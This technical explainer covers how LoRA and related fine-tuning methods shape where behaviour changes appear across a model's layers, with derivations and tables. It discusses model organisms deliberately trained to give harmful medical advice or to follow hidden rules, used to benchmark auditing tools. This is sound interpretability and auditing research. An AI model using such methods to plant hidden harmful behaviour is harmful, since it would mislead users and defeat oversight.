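# How low-rank adaptation and related fine-tuning methods affect where behaviour changes appear across a model's layers

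## What low-rank adaptation changes and what it means for a change to have a location

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to train an existing language model further by freezing its original weights, attaching small matrices to some of its weight matrices, and training only those additions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), at Microsoft, introduced the method in *LoRA*. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, a survey by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), describes it as among the most widely used forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added or selected parameters. Researchers who compare a model before and after LoRA often find the change concentrated in a few of its stacked layers, usually the later ones. This may reflect how the model already worked, and it may also be a by-product of how the training ran.

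In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a small chat model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent situations, the share of answers recommending immediate care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A second copy, trained with the same LoRA settings on correct advice, showed no significant change. The researchers then compared the internal activations of the original and harmful models layer by layer, using a similarity score called linear CKA. The activations had barely changed in the early layers but differed more in the last three, with the largest difference in layer 22. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, which fix chance elements such as starting values and data order, the profiles of change across layers correlated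 at 0.99.

Layer 22 could be where the original model already computed how urgent a symptom sounds, so that training on bad advice had to alter it. It could also be a layer where this kind of training produces large differences whatever the data. The larger models in the same study make it harder to tell which. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the largest difference by linear CKA was at the last layer and came mostly from a few hidden dimensions with very large values. When the researchers standardised every dimension before comparing, the peak for the Llama model moved to layer 13 of 32.

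### The layer, the residual stream and full fine-tuning

A transformer, the architecture behind all of these models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it up the stack. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes for layer ℓ as:

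r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The running vector r is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Suppose the original and tuned models are run on the same text, and let D(ℓ) be the difference between what layer ℓ adds in the two models. Because of that additive form, if training didn't change the token vectors, the gap between the two residual streams after layer m is D(1) + D(2) + … + D(m). A layer can contribute to this sum even if training didn't change its weights, because its input has changed. A large gap after layer 22 therefore does not mean that layer 22 itself contributed much.

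The base model is the model before the training under study. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the base model. Hu and colleagues pointed out that each new task then needs its own set of changes as large as the model, which for GPT-3 meant about 175 billion numbers. They proposed LoRA to avoid this.

### The LoRA update

Take one weight matrix of the base model, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and computes with:

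W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Only A and B train. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k; because everything passes through that narrow middle, the update can alter the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. The constant α sets the scale. (Some later authors, He and colleagues among them, swap the letters A and B.)

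A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, low-rank adaptation trains only A and B, which have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 weights each. Together that is 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% of the number in the original matrix.

In the standard recipe, A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reviews several variants that start with a nonzero BA and adjust the frozen matrix to compensate, so that the model's first outputs still match the base model's. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), tuning the scale α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, if the initial values are scaled appropriately. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate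 than to its other settings. Two runs with the same data and rank can therefore move the weights by quite different amounts.

One such pair of matrices is called an adapter, and in every LoRA run the trainers choose which weight matrices get one. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, for simplicity and to save parameters. In one of their GPT-3 setups, they put rank-4 adapters on only the query and value projections, which cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone comparing that model with its base would find no change in the MLP weights, but only because the trainers had chosen to freeze them.

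Studies of where change appears often discuss three related methods. Bottleneck adapters are small extra networks with a narrow middle, inserted inside each transformer layer so that the signal passes through them in sequence. Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, trains only the constant vectors that a model's layers add to their outputs, which make up about 0.1 million of the 125 million parameters in one version of RoBERTa. The third method is to train steering vectors. In the setup of *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), each layer gets a single vector, initially zero, that is added to the residual stream while all weights stay fixed.

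*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors alone recovered the scores of fully tuned models on standard mathematics benchmarks. A steering vector can push the residual stream in any direction, while a bias inside a layer, the kind BitFit trains, affects the stream only through that layer's frozen function. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows this by working out both gradients. So two methods that train the same number of parameters in the same layer can still differ in the changes they can make.

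### Four meanings of "where"

Someone who says that a fine-tuned behaviour is "in" certain layers may mean any of four things:

- where the trainer allowed parameters to change, which the configuration settles before training starts;
- where the weights moved, for example the size of the update BA in each layer relative to W₀;
- where the activations differ from the base model's on the same text, which is what linear CKA measured in the medical case;
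- which components the behaviour causally depends on, which takes an intervention to find out, such as patching (replacing part of one model's computation with the matching part from another).

These can refer to four different places in one model. Suppose a trainer puts adapters in layers 5 to 20 of a 24-layer model and trains them on bad medical advice. The weights of layer 8 change most, but their main effect is to make the answers shorter. A smaller update in layer 11 adds a vector that marks symptoms as minor. Every later layer then receives altered input and adds something slightly different from before, so the gap from the base model widens and peaks at layer 24, which has no adapter. Restoring layer 11's output to its old value stops the bad advice, but restoring layer 8's does not. The four locations are therefore layers 5 to 20, layer 8, layer 24 and layer 11.

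Adapter placement also limits what an activation comparison can find. If the lowest adapter is in layer 13, layers 1 to 12 produce exactly the base model's activations on the same text. The profile of differences from the base model is therefore guaranteed to start flat and rise after layer 12, so an analyst can't learn anything about the behaviour from that pattern.

Real measurements disagree in the same way. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), fine-tuning the speech model HuBERT-Base with LoRA at every layer left its representations close to the original up to layer 9 but changed them sharply in the final three layers. Yet the adapter placements that worked best combined the top and bottom layers, and the study does not explain the mismatch. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), researchers intervened on components of LoRA-tuned language models to find which ones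 shifted the predictions. The important layers were a set of early ones shared across tasks, plus middle and late ones that varied by task. Measuring only a steady increase in activation changes toward the output would not have suggested that the early layers were important.

In a causal test on the medical case, Ciaperoni and colleagues also replaced the harmful model's hidden state at layer 22 with the base model's, and the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8% to 22.6%. Doing the same at layer 3 brought no recovery. This is better evidence than the similarity score because it connects that depth to the behaviour. But the hidden state at layer 22 includes the contributions of all the layers up to that point, so the swap undoes many layers' changes at once. The result is equally compatible with layer 22's own adapter causing most of the change and with an update at layer 10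 whose effect persisted to layer 22.

### The two explanations and what each predicts

On the learned-structure explanation, a change appears in certain layers because the base model's existing computation makes those layers suited to it. For example, if a model already represents urgency at some depth, that depth is the natural place to alter its advice about urgency. On the optimisation-effect explanation, the location results from the mechanics of training: the size of the gradients (which measure how the error changes with each weight), the optimiser, the learning rate, the initialisation, or the placement of the adapters.

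The second explanation is that later layers may receive larger updates simply because they are closer to the point where training measures the error. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, found that change increased toward the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, across several architectures and training objectives. Some of those runs used LoRA at all layers. Because this pattern is common to fine-tuning in general, a late peak in any one model is weak evidence about the particular behaviour it was trained to produce.

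The explanations come apart, at least partly, when an experimenter changes one thing about the training and holds the behaviour constant.

| What varies | Prediction of learned structure | Prediction of an optimisation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The location stays put | It moves if random initialisation caused it, and stays if something systematic did |
| Optimiser or learning rate | The location stays put once the runs reach the same behaviour | It shifts, and a slope due to update size disappears when all layers change by equal fractions |
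| Adapter placement | Training works best with adapters in the suited layers and worse elsewhere | Training works about equally well in many places, and the change follows the adapters |
| Training method | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning alter the same layers | Methods that distribute their updates differently alter different layers |

The seed test is the weakest of these, but it is common because it is easy to run. A stable result can be consistent with both explanations. If late layers receive larger gradients in every run, every seed will give a late peak. The correlation of 0.99 in the medical case rules out an accident of initialisation or data order, but not a systematic effect of the optimiser. Ciaperoni and colleagues did not vary the optimiser or the placement of the adapters.

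Adapter placement is a stronger test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) keeps capacity fixed by training adapters of the same rank in only the early, middle or late layers. But because the residual stream carries information upward, an adapter in layer 4 can supply a signal that frozen layer 18 can already use. Success with early adapters would then show that the behaviour can start there, but layer 18 might still be essential to it. Comparisons between training methods have a similar limitation, since LoRA and full fine-tuning both send gradients back through the same base model. If both methods point to the same layer, the reason may be the model's structure or the gradient sizes they share.

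The explanations are also compatible. The gradient that reaches a given layer has passed backwards through every layer above it, so its size depends partly on the structure the base model has already learned. A model can also have several layers where a behaviour would fit, with the optimiser settling on whichever one responds fastest. Billa's main experiment gave mixed results. When he forced all layers to change by the same fraction of their weights at each step, the rise toward the output survived for some combinations of architecture and objective and collapsed for others. He concludes that the pattern is a composite.

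### Why interpretability research depends on the answer

Much of the work on reading models' internals uses model organisms, which are test models that researchers have deliberately given a particular behaviour. LoRA is a common way to make them. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding hidden behaviours, uses rank-64 adapters to instil them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. *Pando* (2026) has 720 models that follow hidden decision rules, all trained with rank-8 LoRA. If LoRA tends to put changes at particular depths, tools that perform well on these collections may do so partly because they look at those depths.

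Researchers also base advice on such maps. In a sample report for auditors of the medical model, Ciaperoni and colleagues rightly label the similarity result as correlational. Based on the patching and steering tests, they recommend either intervening on activations at layer 22 or curating the training data. That may well work for this model. Whether layer 22 is also the place to intervene in a model that acquired the same behaviour through full fine-tuning depends on which explanation holds.

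There is good evidence that the training recipe affects what interpretability tools can find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with seven training techniques and tuned nearly all of them to show each behaviour at similar rates, but the success of their tools still varied widely between techniques. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 of the Pando models and retrained each from the same base model on the same hidden rule, but with pairs of preferred and rejected answers in place of plain examples. The logit lens, a standard tool that translates activations into words, tended to get better at recovering the rule when retraining restored more of a model's general ability. These studies scored how readily a tool recovered the behaviour, and a recipe could change that without changing the behaviour's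 depth in the model, or the reverse.

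## What the training gradient does to adapters at different depths

If the mechanics of training determine which layers a behaviour change appears in, the cause should be the size of the gradients of the loss (the training error) at each depth and how the optimiser turns them into weight changes. Much of this can be derived algebraically from the definition of LoRA.

### The gradients of A and B

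Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix W. It has d rows and k columns, like W. A small change dW alters the loss by the sum of the products of matching entries of G and dW. LoRA computes with W = W₀ + sBA, where s = α/r, so small changes to B and A produce dW = s(dB·A + B·dA). Putting this into the sum and collecting the terms for each factor gives:

gradient for B = sGAᵀ

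gradient for A = sBᵀG

In the standard recipe B starts at zero. The gradient for A is then zero as well, so only B moves at the first step. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η, which takes B from zero to −ηsGAᵀ. The weight matrix therefore changes by:

ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weight matrix by −ηG. The extra factor in LoRA's update, AᵀA, is a k by k matrix of rank at most r, built from random numbers. Random rows in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so AᵀA is approximately a constant times a projection onto r random directions. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) accordingly treats LoRA with a frozen A as full fine-tuning with randomly perturbed gradients. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) extends the formula to many steps by replacing G with the running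 sum of gradients, an approximation that assumes the steps are small.

The projection restricts only the update's input. For an input x, the output ΔWx depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax, but it can point in any direction that G uses. Freezing B at a nonzero value and training A would instead restrict the output and leave the input unrestricted. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) found that freezing A beat freezing B by 12 to 20 percentage points at rank 2 on a task that required answers in a fixed JSON format. The advantage narrowed in most of their comparisons above rank 8.

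### What changes with the random seed

For a matrix with k = 4096 and an adapter of rank 8, the projection keeps on average 8/4096, or about 0.2%, of the squared size of G. A second seed gives a different A, which keeps a different 0.2%. The cosine similarity between the two updates, flattened into vectors, averages about r/k, or 0.002, so the two runs move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

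Yet both updates lower the loss. To first order, each changes the loss by −ηs² times the squared size of GAᵀ, which is never positive and has the same average for every seed. Both also write only in directions that full fine-tuning would have used, because every column of GAᵀA is a combination of the columns of G. If G has essentially one output direction, both updates write along it, and with the same sign on inputs like those in the training data. A cosine near zero between two trained adapters is therefore poor evidence that they do different things.

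When comparing layers at different depths, the size of the step matters more than its direction. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* that, averaged over random draws of A with uniform starting values in the usual range, the squared gradient for B is s²r/(3k) times the squared size of the full gradient G. A given kind of matrix normally has the same width k in every layer, so if every adapter also has the same rank r and scale s, the expected squared gradient for B varies across layers in proportion to the squared size of G. A single draw can differ considerably from this average when the rank is small and G has few directions. Because these differences are independent between layers, they can make the profile over depth more uneven but don't create a systematic slope toward the output.

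### How large the gradient is at each depth

For a single token, G is the product of two vectors, the input x to the matrix and the error signal δ, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The size of G is therefore the size of x times the size of δ. The residual stream carries the error signal at the top back down unchanged, and each layer adds a contribution on the way, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that gradients are largest near the output. If every layer instead replaced the previous layer's output, δ near the bottom would be a product of terms from all the layers above, and it could shrink or grow steadily with distance from the loss.

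Zhang and colleagues measured the expected adapter gradient for every attention and MLP projection in two models, before and during training on four datasets. In each model, the down-projection (the last matrix in the MLP) of one early layer stood out. This was layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting from 0. On one instruction dataset, the Qwen matrix accounted for 14.7% to 18.2% of the total over 252 matrices. It ranked first before training and at all six later checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues trace the peak to an input concentrated in a few channels, which coincides with a large error signal at shallow depth.

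In these two models, the largest starting gradient is near the bottom of the stack, so if gradient size alone determined how much each layer changes, early layers would change most. This counts against the simplest optimisation-effect explanation, that late layers change most because they are nearest the loss. Pre-training produced the early gradient peak, so the peak is also an example of learned structure determining gradient size. The measure is an imperfect guide to training because it averages the squared gradients of individual examples, so a matrix can score high even when those gradients point in opposite directions and largely cancel within a batch.

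### Plain gradient descent and Adam

With Adam, a large gradient need not produce a large change. What follows is a derivation from Adam's update rule and not a measurement.

Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, and the gradient is 1 in one layer and 0.01 in the other. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent moves the weights by η and 0.01η. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (m) and its square (v), corrects both for having started at zero, and takes a step of size ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. At the first step, the corrected m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Ignoring ε, the weights move by η × 1/1 and η × 0.01/0.01, so both move by η.

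Over later steps, whether the gradient keeps its sign matters more than its size. The table shows one weight over 100 steps with Adam's usual averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999) and a gradient of fixed size.

| Gradient over 100 steps | Distance moved, plain gradient descent | Distance moved, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1, constant sign | 100η | 100η |
| Size 1, random sign | about 10η | about 10η |
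| Size 1, alternating sign | 0 | less than 2η |
| Size 0.01, constant sign | η | 100η |

Under Adam, a weight with a small, steady gradient ends up about ten times further from its starting value than a weight whose gradient is 100 times larger but random in sign. Under plain gradient descent, the weight with the larger gradient ends up further from its starting value.

In a LoRA adapter, the first Adam step moves every entry of B by about η, whatever the layer, unless its gradient is negligible. Adapters of the same shape therefore start out changing by similar amounts at every depth. These changes are larger relative to W₀ in layers whose original weights are small, a difference that equal-step controls remove. They also affect the loss by different amounts. Each layer's step lowers the loss by about η times the sum of that layer's gradient sizes, so if one layer's gradients are 100 times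 as large as another's, its step lowers the loss about 100 times as much.

Several features of real training limit how far the derivation goes:

- AdamW, the common variant, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This weight decay does not depend on the gradient.
- Gradient clipping scales all gradients down together when their combined size exceeds a cap. That leaves Adam's first step almost unchanged, but afterwards it gives batches with large gradients less influence on the running averages.
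- The average of squares has a memory of roughly 1,000 steps, so a layer whose gradients start large and then shrink will take small steps for a long time.
- Real gradients change as the other layers move, while the table holds them fixed.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NormTune*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning examples and summed the absolute weight changes in each layer. The most updated layer changed about six times as much as the least updated one, both in full fine-tuning and in low-rank methods such as LoRA. In the low-rank runs, the ratio was already about six after 30 steps. We can't tell from this ratio how much the optimiser evened out the updates across layers, because there was no matching run with plain gradient descent.

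Li and colleagues also offer a reason why early layers may change less. They separated a small group of high-loss tokens, mostly words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that mark a turn in the reasoning, from the rest. The gradients from the two groups conflicted in early layers and were more compatible in deeper ones. They infer that the conflict weakens the early updates. If the optimiser is Adam, the conflict would also have to make the early gradients less consistent from batch to batch, because Adam would divide out a constant reduction in gradient size.

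On the reasoning data, the low-rank methods updated the layers less than full fine-tuning did, especially the early ones. Li and colleagues did not see such a large early shortfall in rank-8 runs on commonsense questions or long government reports, so how much each layer changes depends partly on the training data. When they gave the weakly updated layers higher learning rates, the average accuracy of rank-8 LoRA on four reasoning benchmarks rose by 24.24%. This suggests that a layer that changes little can still have something useful to learn. But their method only raises learning rates above the base value, so part of the gain may come from faster training overall.

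Exact theory does not yet cover these training dynamics. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) solve the case of a rank-one LoRA update to a single attention layer, and find that imperfect pre-training affects fine-tuning much like added noise. They describe the weights that minimise the loss and leave learning dynamics to future work. Because their model has only one layer, their results do not cover differences between depths.

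### Training a few chosen entries of B

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, tested how much gradient consistency matters. They froze A, set B to zero, and trained only a small number of B's entries. In some runs they chose these entries at random. In others they first ran 50 training examples through the model and chose the entries with the largest average gradient. This average is large only if an entry's gradient is large and mostly keeps the same sign across examples. Choosing entries by average squared gradient, which ignores sign, usually led to similar accuracy.

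The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers with a next-token loss. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. At the start of training, the researchers measured three properties of the gradients: the effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions the gradients use), the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps, and the share of the gradient that remains when successive steps are added together. They used two datasets, GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Each cell below gives supervised fine-tuning first and GRPO second.

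| Qwen2.5 model and data | Effective rank | Cosine between steps | Share that accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 2.6 / 21.8 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.28 |
| 3B, MATH | 5.8 / 7.7 | 0.61 / −0.03 | 0.81 / 0.22 |
| 7B, MATH | 2.0 / 8.8 | 0.85 / −0.03 | 0.93 / 0.18 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 2.3 / 24.4 | 0.87 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 4.0 / 6.6 | 0.78 / −0.04 | 0.88 / 0.22 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 1.5 / 2.7 | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.78 |
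| 7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 12.6 / 5.9 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.52 |

The paper's main text attributes cosines of about 0.87 and 0.08, and accumulation of 93% and 34%, to its table of MATH results, but these are the GSM8K figures for the 1.5B model. The contrast in the smaller base models is still large on both datasets. However, the mistake makes it easier to miss that GRPO gradients are fairly consistent for the 7B model on GSM8K.

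Sehanobish and Lovering argue that supervised gradients keep pointing the same way, so almost any set of entries can accumulate a useful update, whereas GRPO gradients mostly cancel, so only entries whose gradients have a consistent sign can do so. The same logic applies in the Adam example, and both kinds of run used AdamW. The GSM8K accuracies, in percent, support only part of the argument. The column for selected entries uses the average-gradient score.

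| Model and training | Base model | Random entries | Selected entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 9.5 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 37.6 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 81.4 |

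Under GRPO, the choice of which entries to train mattered a great deal. In the 1.5B model, training 10,000 selected entries out of about 20.6 million in B matched full LoRA, while training 10,000 random ones achieved almost nothing. But random entries also failed under supervised training in the 1.5B and 3B models, where each run trained 5,000 entries. In the 1.5B model, the supervised gradients had a cosine of 0.87 between steps, which should have made placement unimportant according to the researchers' explanation. The 7B result under GRPO also conflicts with that explanation, since 78% of the model's gradient accumulated and random placement still failed.

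Their main evidence that placement matters little under supervised training comes from instruction tuning on the Alpaca dataset. The 1.5B model scored 61.6 with random entries and 62.4 with full LoRA, compared with 53.0 for the base model. In the 3B and 7B models, however, full LoRA gained only 1.1 and 0.6 points over the base model, so there was little room for placement to make a difference.

Gradient size, a simpler factor than gradient consistency, may explain much of the pattern. The top 0.05% of entries held about 8% to 15% of the squared gradient, while a random set of that size would hold 0.05%. Adam can move random entries as far as selected ones, but moving a weight with a tiny gradient barely changes the loss. Gradient consistency could also matter, but the accuracies alone do not separate the two factors.

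The researchers' small synthetic test does not separate them either. They trained a two-layer network on a target that required changes across many entries, then on one that required changes in only a few. Random placement worked for the first target and failed for the second. However, they used Adam with clean gradients for the first and plain stochastic gradient descent with added noise for the second. Changing the optimiser is enough to alter how far entries with small gradients move, so the test confounds the shape of the target with the optimiser.

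The jump from 9.5% to 64.2% is also hard to interpret. An appendix to the same paper lists the untrained 1.5B model at 44.5% on GSM8K, not 9.5%, and does not explain the difference. The grading reads only the number after a set marker, so part of the gain may be the model learning the answer format. That would not explain why the model did not learn the format with random entries.

### Early parameters and late changes in prediction

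Most of the selected entries were in the first layers. In the base Qwen2.5 3B and 7B models, the first five layers held 70% to 98% of the 10,000 entries with the largest average gradient. Sehanobish and Lovering computed these scores with the supervised loss even for the GRPO runs, so the concentration in early layers is not specific to reinforcement learning. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found about depth, but the two studies agree less about the type of matrix. In the 7B Qwen model, the selected entries were mostly in the attention value and output projections, with almost none in the MLP down-projections. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored on Alpaca, about 92% were in down-projections.

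To test whether entries with large gradients before training also matter afterwards, the researchers set entries of B in fully trained LoRA adapters back to zero, either in order of average squared gradient or at random. Accuracy fell faster with ordered removal in all four combinations of model and dataset. For the 7B model on MATH, where LoRA had added 21.6 points, the gap between the two methods reached 12.2 points.

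Under GRPO, the mean squared movement of high-scoring entries was 1.35 to 2.05 times that of random entries, but under supervised training it was only 0.24 to 0.46 times as large. They may move less under supervised training because entries with large gradients fit quickly, after which their gradients start to change sign. A map of starting gradients can therefore differ from a map of weight changes, even within one adapter.

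The early concentration was stable when the seed changed. Across eight initialisations (four seeds, each scored in both ways), the first five layers contained 71.7% of selected entries in Qwen2.5-3B, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and 98.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The individual entries were much less stable, and only 42% to 54% of them remained selected after random noise as large as A itself was added. The algebra predicts this pattern, because A determines which entries of B have large gradients and G determines which layers do. Every seed used the same base model and therefore the same G, so the stability across seeds is consistent with both explanations.

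Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same architecture as the base Qwen2.5-7B, but only 18% of its selected entries were in early layers, and most of the rest were in the middle and late ones. Architecture alone can't explain this difference. What the model had already learned is a likely cause, though differences in the scoring data could contribute. Instruction tuning does not always shift the entries this way; in both Llama instruct models, more than 96% of them were still in the first five layers.

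In a version of Qwen2.5-7B that also takes images, 73% of the entries selected for a visual mathematics task were in the vision encoder. Sehanobish and Lovering take this to mean that vision was the bottleneck for the task. But the vision encoder comes first in the computation, so the usual concentration of selected entries near the input would give the same result.

After GRPO training on MATH, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the model's 25 most likely next tokens at each layer with the base model's. The lists differed most in the later layers, although most of the trained entries were in the early ones. Random entries had moved by a similar total amount but barely changed the predictions. In the 1.5B model, their final-layer difference was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.263 for the selected entries.

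Sehanobish and Lovering conclude that the effects of updates to early layers compound as they pass through the stack. The additive residual stream allows this, so weight changes near the input may be responsible even when a tuned model's predictions depart from the base model's mainly near the output. However, on GSM8K the selected entries in the 3B and 7B models also formed a smaller cluster near the output, and a similar cluster in the MATH runs could have caused some of the late change directly. Repeating the training with the late entries frozen would show how much.

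## Measuring change layer by layer in trained models

A depth profile plots a measure of change against layer position. Researchers compute it after training by comparing either the weights of the base and tuned models or their activations on the same text. Every measure misses some kinds of change, so the profile for one model can peak at different layers depending on the measure used.

### Weight change

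The most direct measure is relative weight change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where W is the base model's matrix, ΔW is the trained update ((α/r)BA for LoRA), and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *RSRA* (2026), a method for choosing the rank of each adapter, uses 0.01 as a rough value for a trained LoRA update, which means the update's norm is about 1% of W's.

This ratio shows which parameters moved, but it doesn't account for the inputs that reach them. Suppose layers 8 and 12 each have a rank-1 update with a ratio of 0.01. In layer 8, the direction in A overlaps with the input at every token, so the update changes every output of its matrix. In layer 12, that direction is perpendicular to every input, so the update has no effect on the outputs. *RSRA* accounts for inputs by applying an artificial update of the same relative size to each matrix in turn and measuring how far the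 layer's hidden states move.

### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Let X and Y hold the base and tuned models' activations at one layer, with one row per token or text and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), the score from the medical example, is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It runs from 0 to 1, and profiles of change usually plot 1 − CKA. Procrustes distance uses the same matrices, each scaled to norm 1. It rotates Y (or reflects it) to fit X as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains:

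Procrustes distance = minimum over rotations R of ‖X − YR‖

This distance runs from 0 to √2. Billa used both measures because earlier work had shown that CKA values can change a lot even when a network's behaviour changes little. In his ordinary training runs, the two measures always agreed on whether change rose or fell with depth.

1 − CKA and the Procrustes distance can still differ greatly in size. For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated dimensions, one holding 99% of the variance and the other 1%. If fine-tuning replaces only the smaller one with unrelated values of the same variance, CKA is 0.9801/0.9802, so 1 − CKA is only about 0.0001. The Procrustes distance is √0.02, or about 0.14, a tenth of its maximum. CKA squares the covariances, so dimensions with very large values get most of the weight. This is why standardising the dimensions could move the peak in the medical Llama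 model.

Neither measure responds to rotation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that if training only rotated the activations, CKA would stay near 1 no matter how far the cosine similarity between individual vectors fell. But a rotation can greatly affect the model, because later layers read particular directions of the residual stream.

Subtracting the mean also hides some changes. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every token's activation, as adding a steering vector does, the subtraction removes that vector and both measures show no change at that layer.

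Subtracting the mean can also create an apparent change. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) compared each layer's input with its output at a special token that opens every text. At the first layer, this token's input vector is the same for every text, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. The measured similarity was therefore near zero, which made the first layer look highly important. Yet training that layer or leaving it out changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

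### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and U is the matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h(ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation step. Researchers can compare the highest-scoring tokens in the two models or check them against the correct answer. The method misses information held in directions that U does not convert into token scores, even if a later layer will move that information into directions that U does convert. It therefore tends to show changes in later layers than where they begin.

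In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and applied the logit lens to them. Early layers scored poorly before and after training, and most of the improvement appeared in later layers. An early change that later layers convert into the right answer would produce the same pattern.

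Searching many layers for meaningful words also produces chance hits. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) used the output matrix to rank words along the main directions of LoRA updates. For every adapter, most of the command words from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, ranked first for at least one combination of layer, direction and sign. A first-place ranking therefore revealed little about any one adapter.

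A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In one common design, the feature strengths are:

z = f((h − b)W_enc)

where b and W_enc are learned, and f sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Researchers run both models' activations through an SAE trained on the base model and compare the strengths. The comparison misses changes that the dictionary cannot represent, and it exaggerates small ones that carry a feature across its threshold.

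In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained new SAEs on the differences between LoRA-tuned and base activations in Gemma-2-9B, and compared their features with those of SAEs for the base model. The cosine similarity between each new feature and its closest base-model feature averaged about 0.07. The paper compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, which is correct for a single random pair. But the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so the observed similarity was close to chance. This fits the paper's conclusion that LoRA creates features the base dictionary lacks, but new features that had barely trained would give a similar figure.

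### How a change at layer 5 can peak at layer 20

Suppose fine-tuning a 20-layer model changes only layer 5, which now adds an extra vector of length 1 to the residual stream at every token. If the later layers do not respond to this vector, it is still there at layer 20.

Now suppose each later layer adds 10% of the difference it receives, in the same direction, so the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer. Suppose also that the base model's residual stream grows steadily from length 10 at layer 5 to length 100 at layer 20.

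| Layer | Weights changed | Difference added by this layer | Total difference | Total as a share of the base stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 10 | No | 0.15 | 1.61 | 7.5% |
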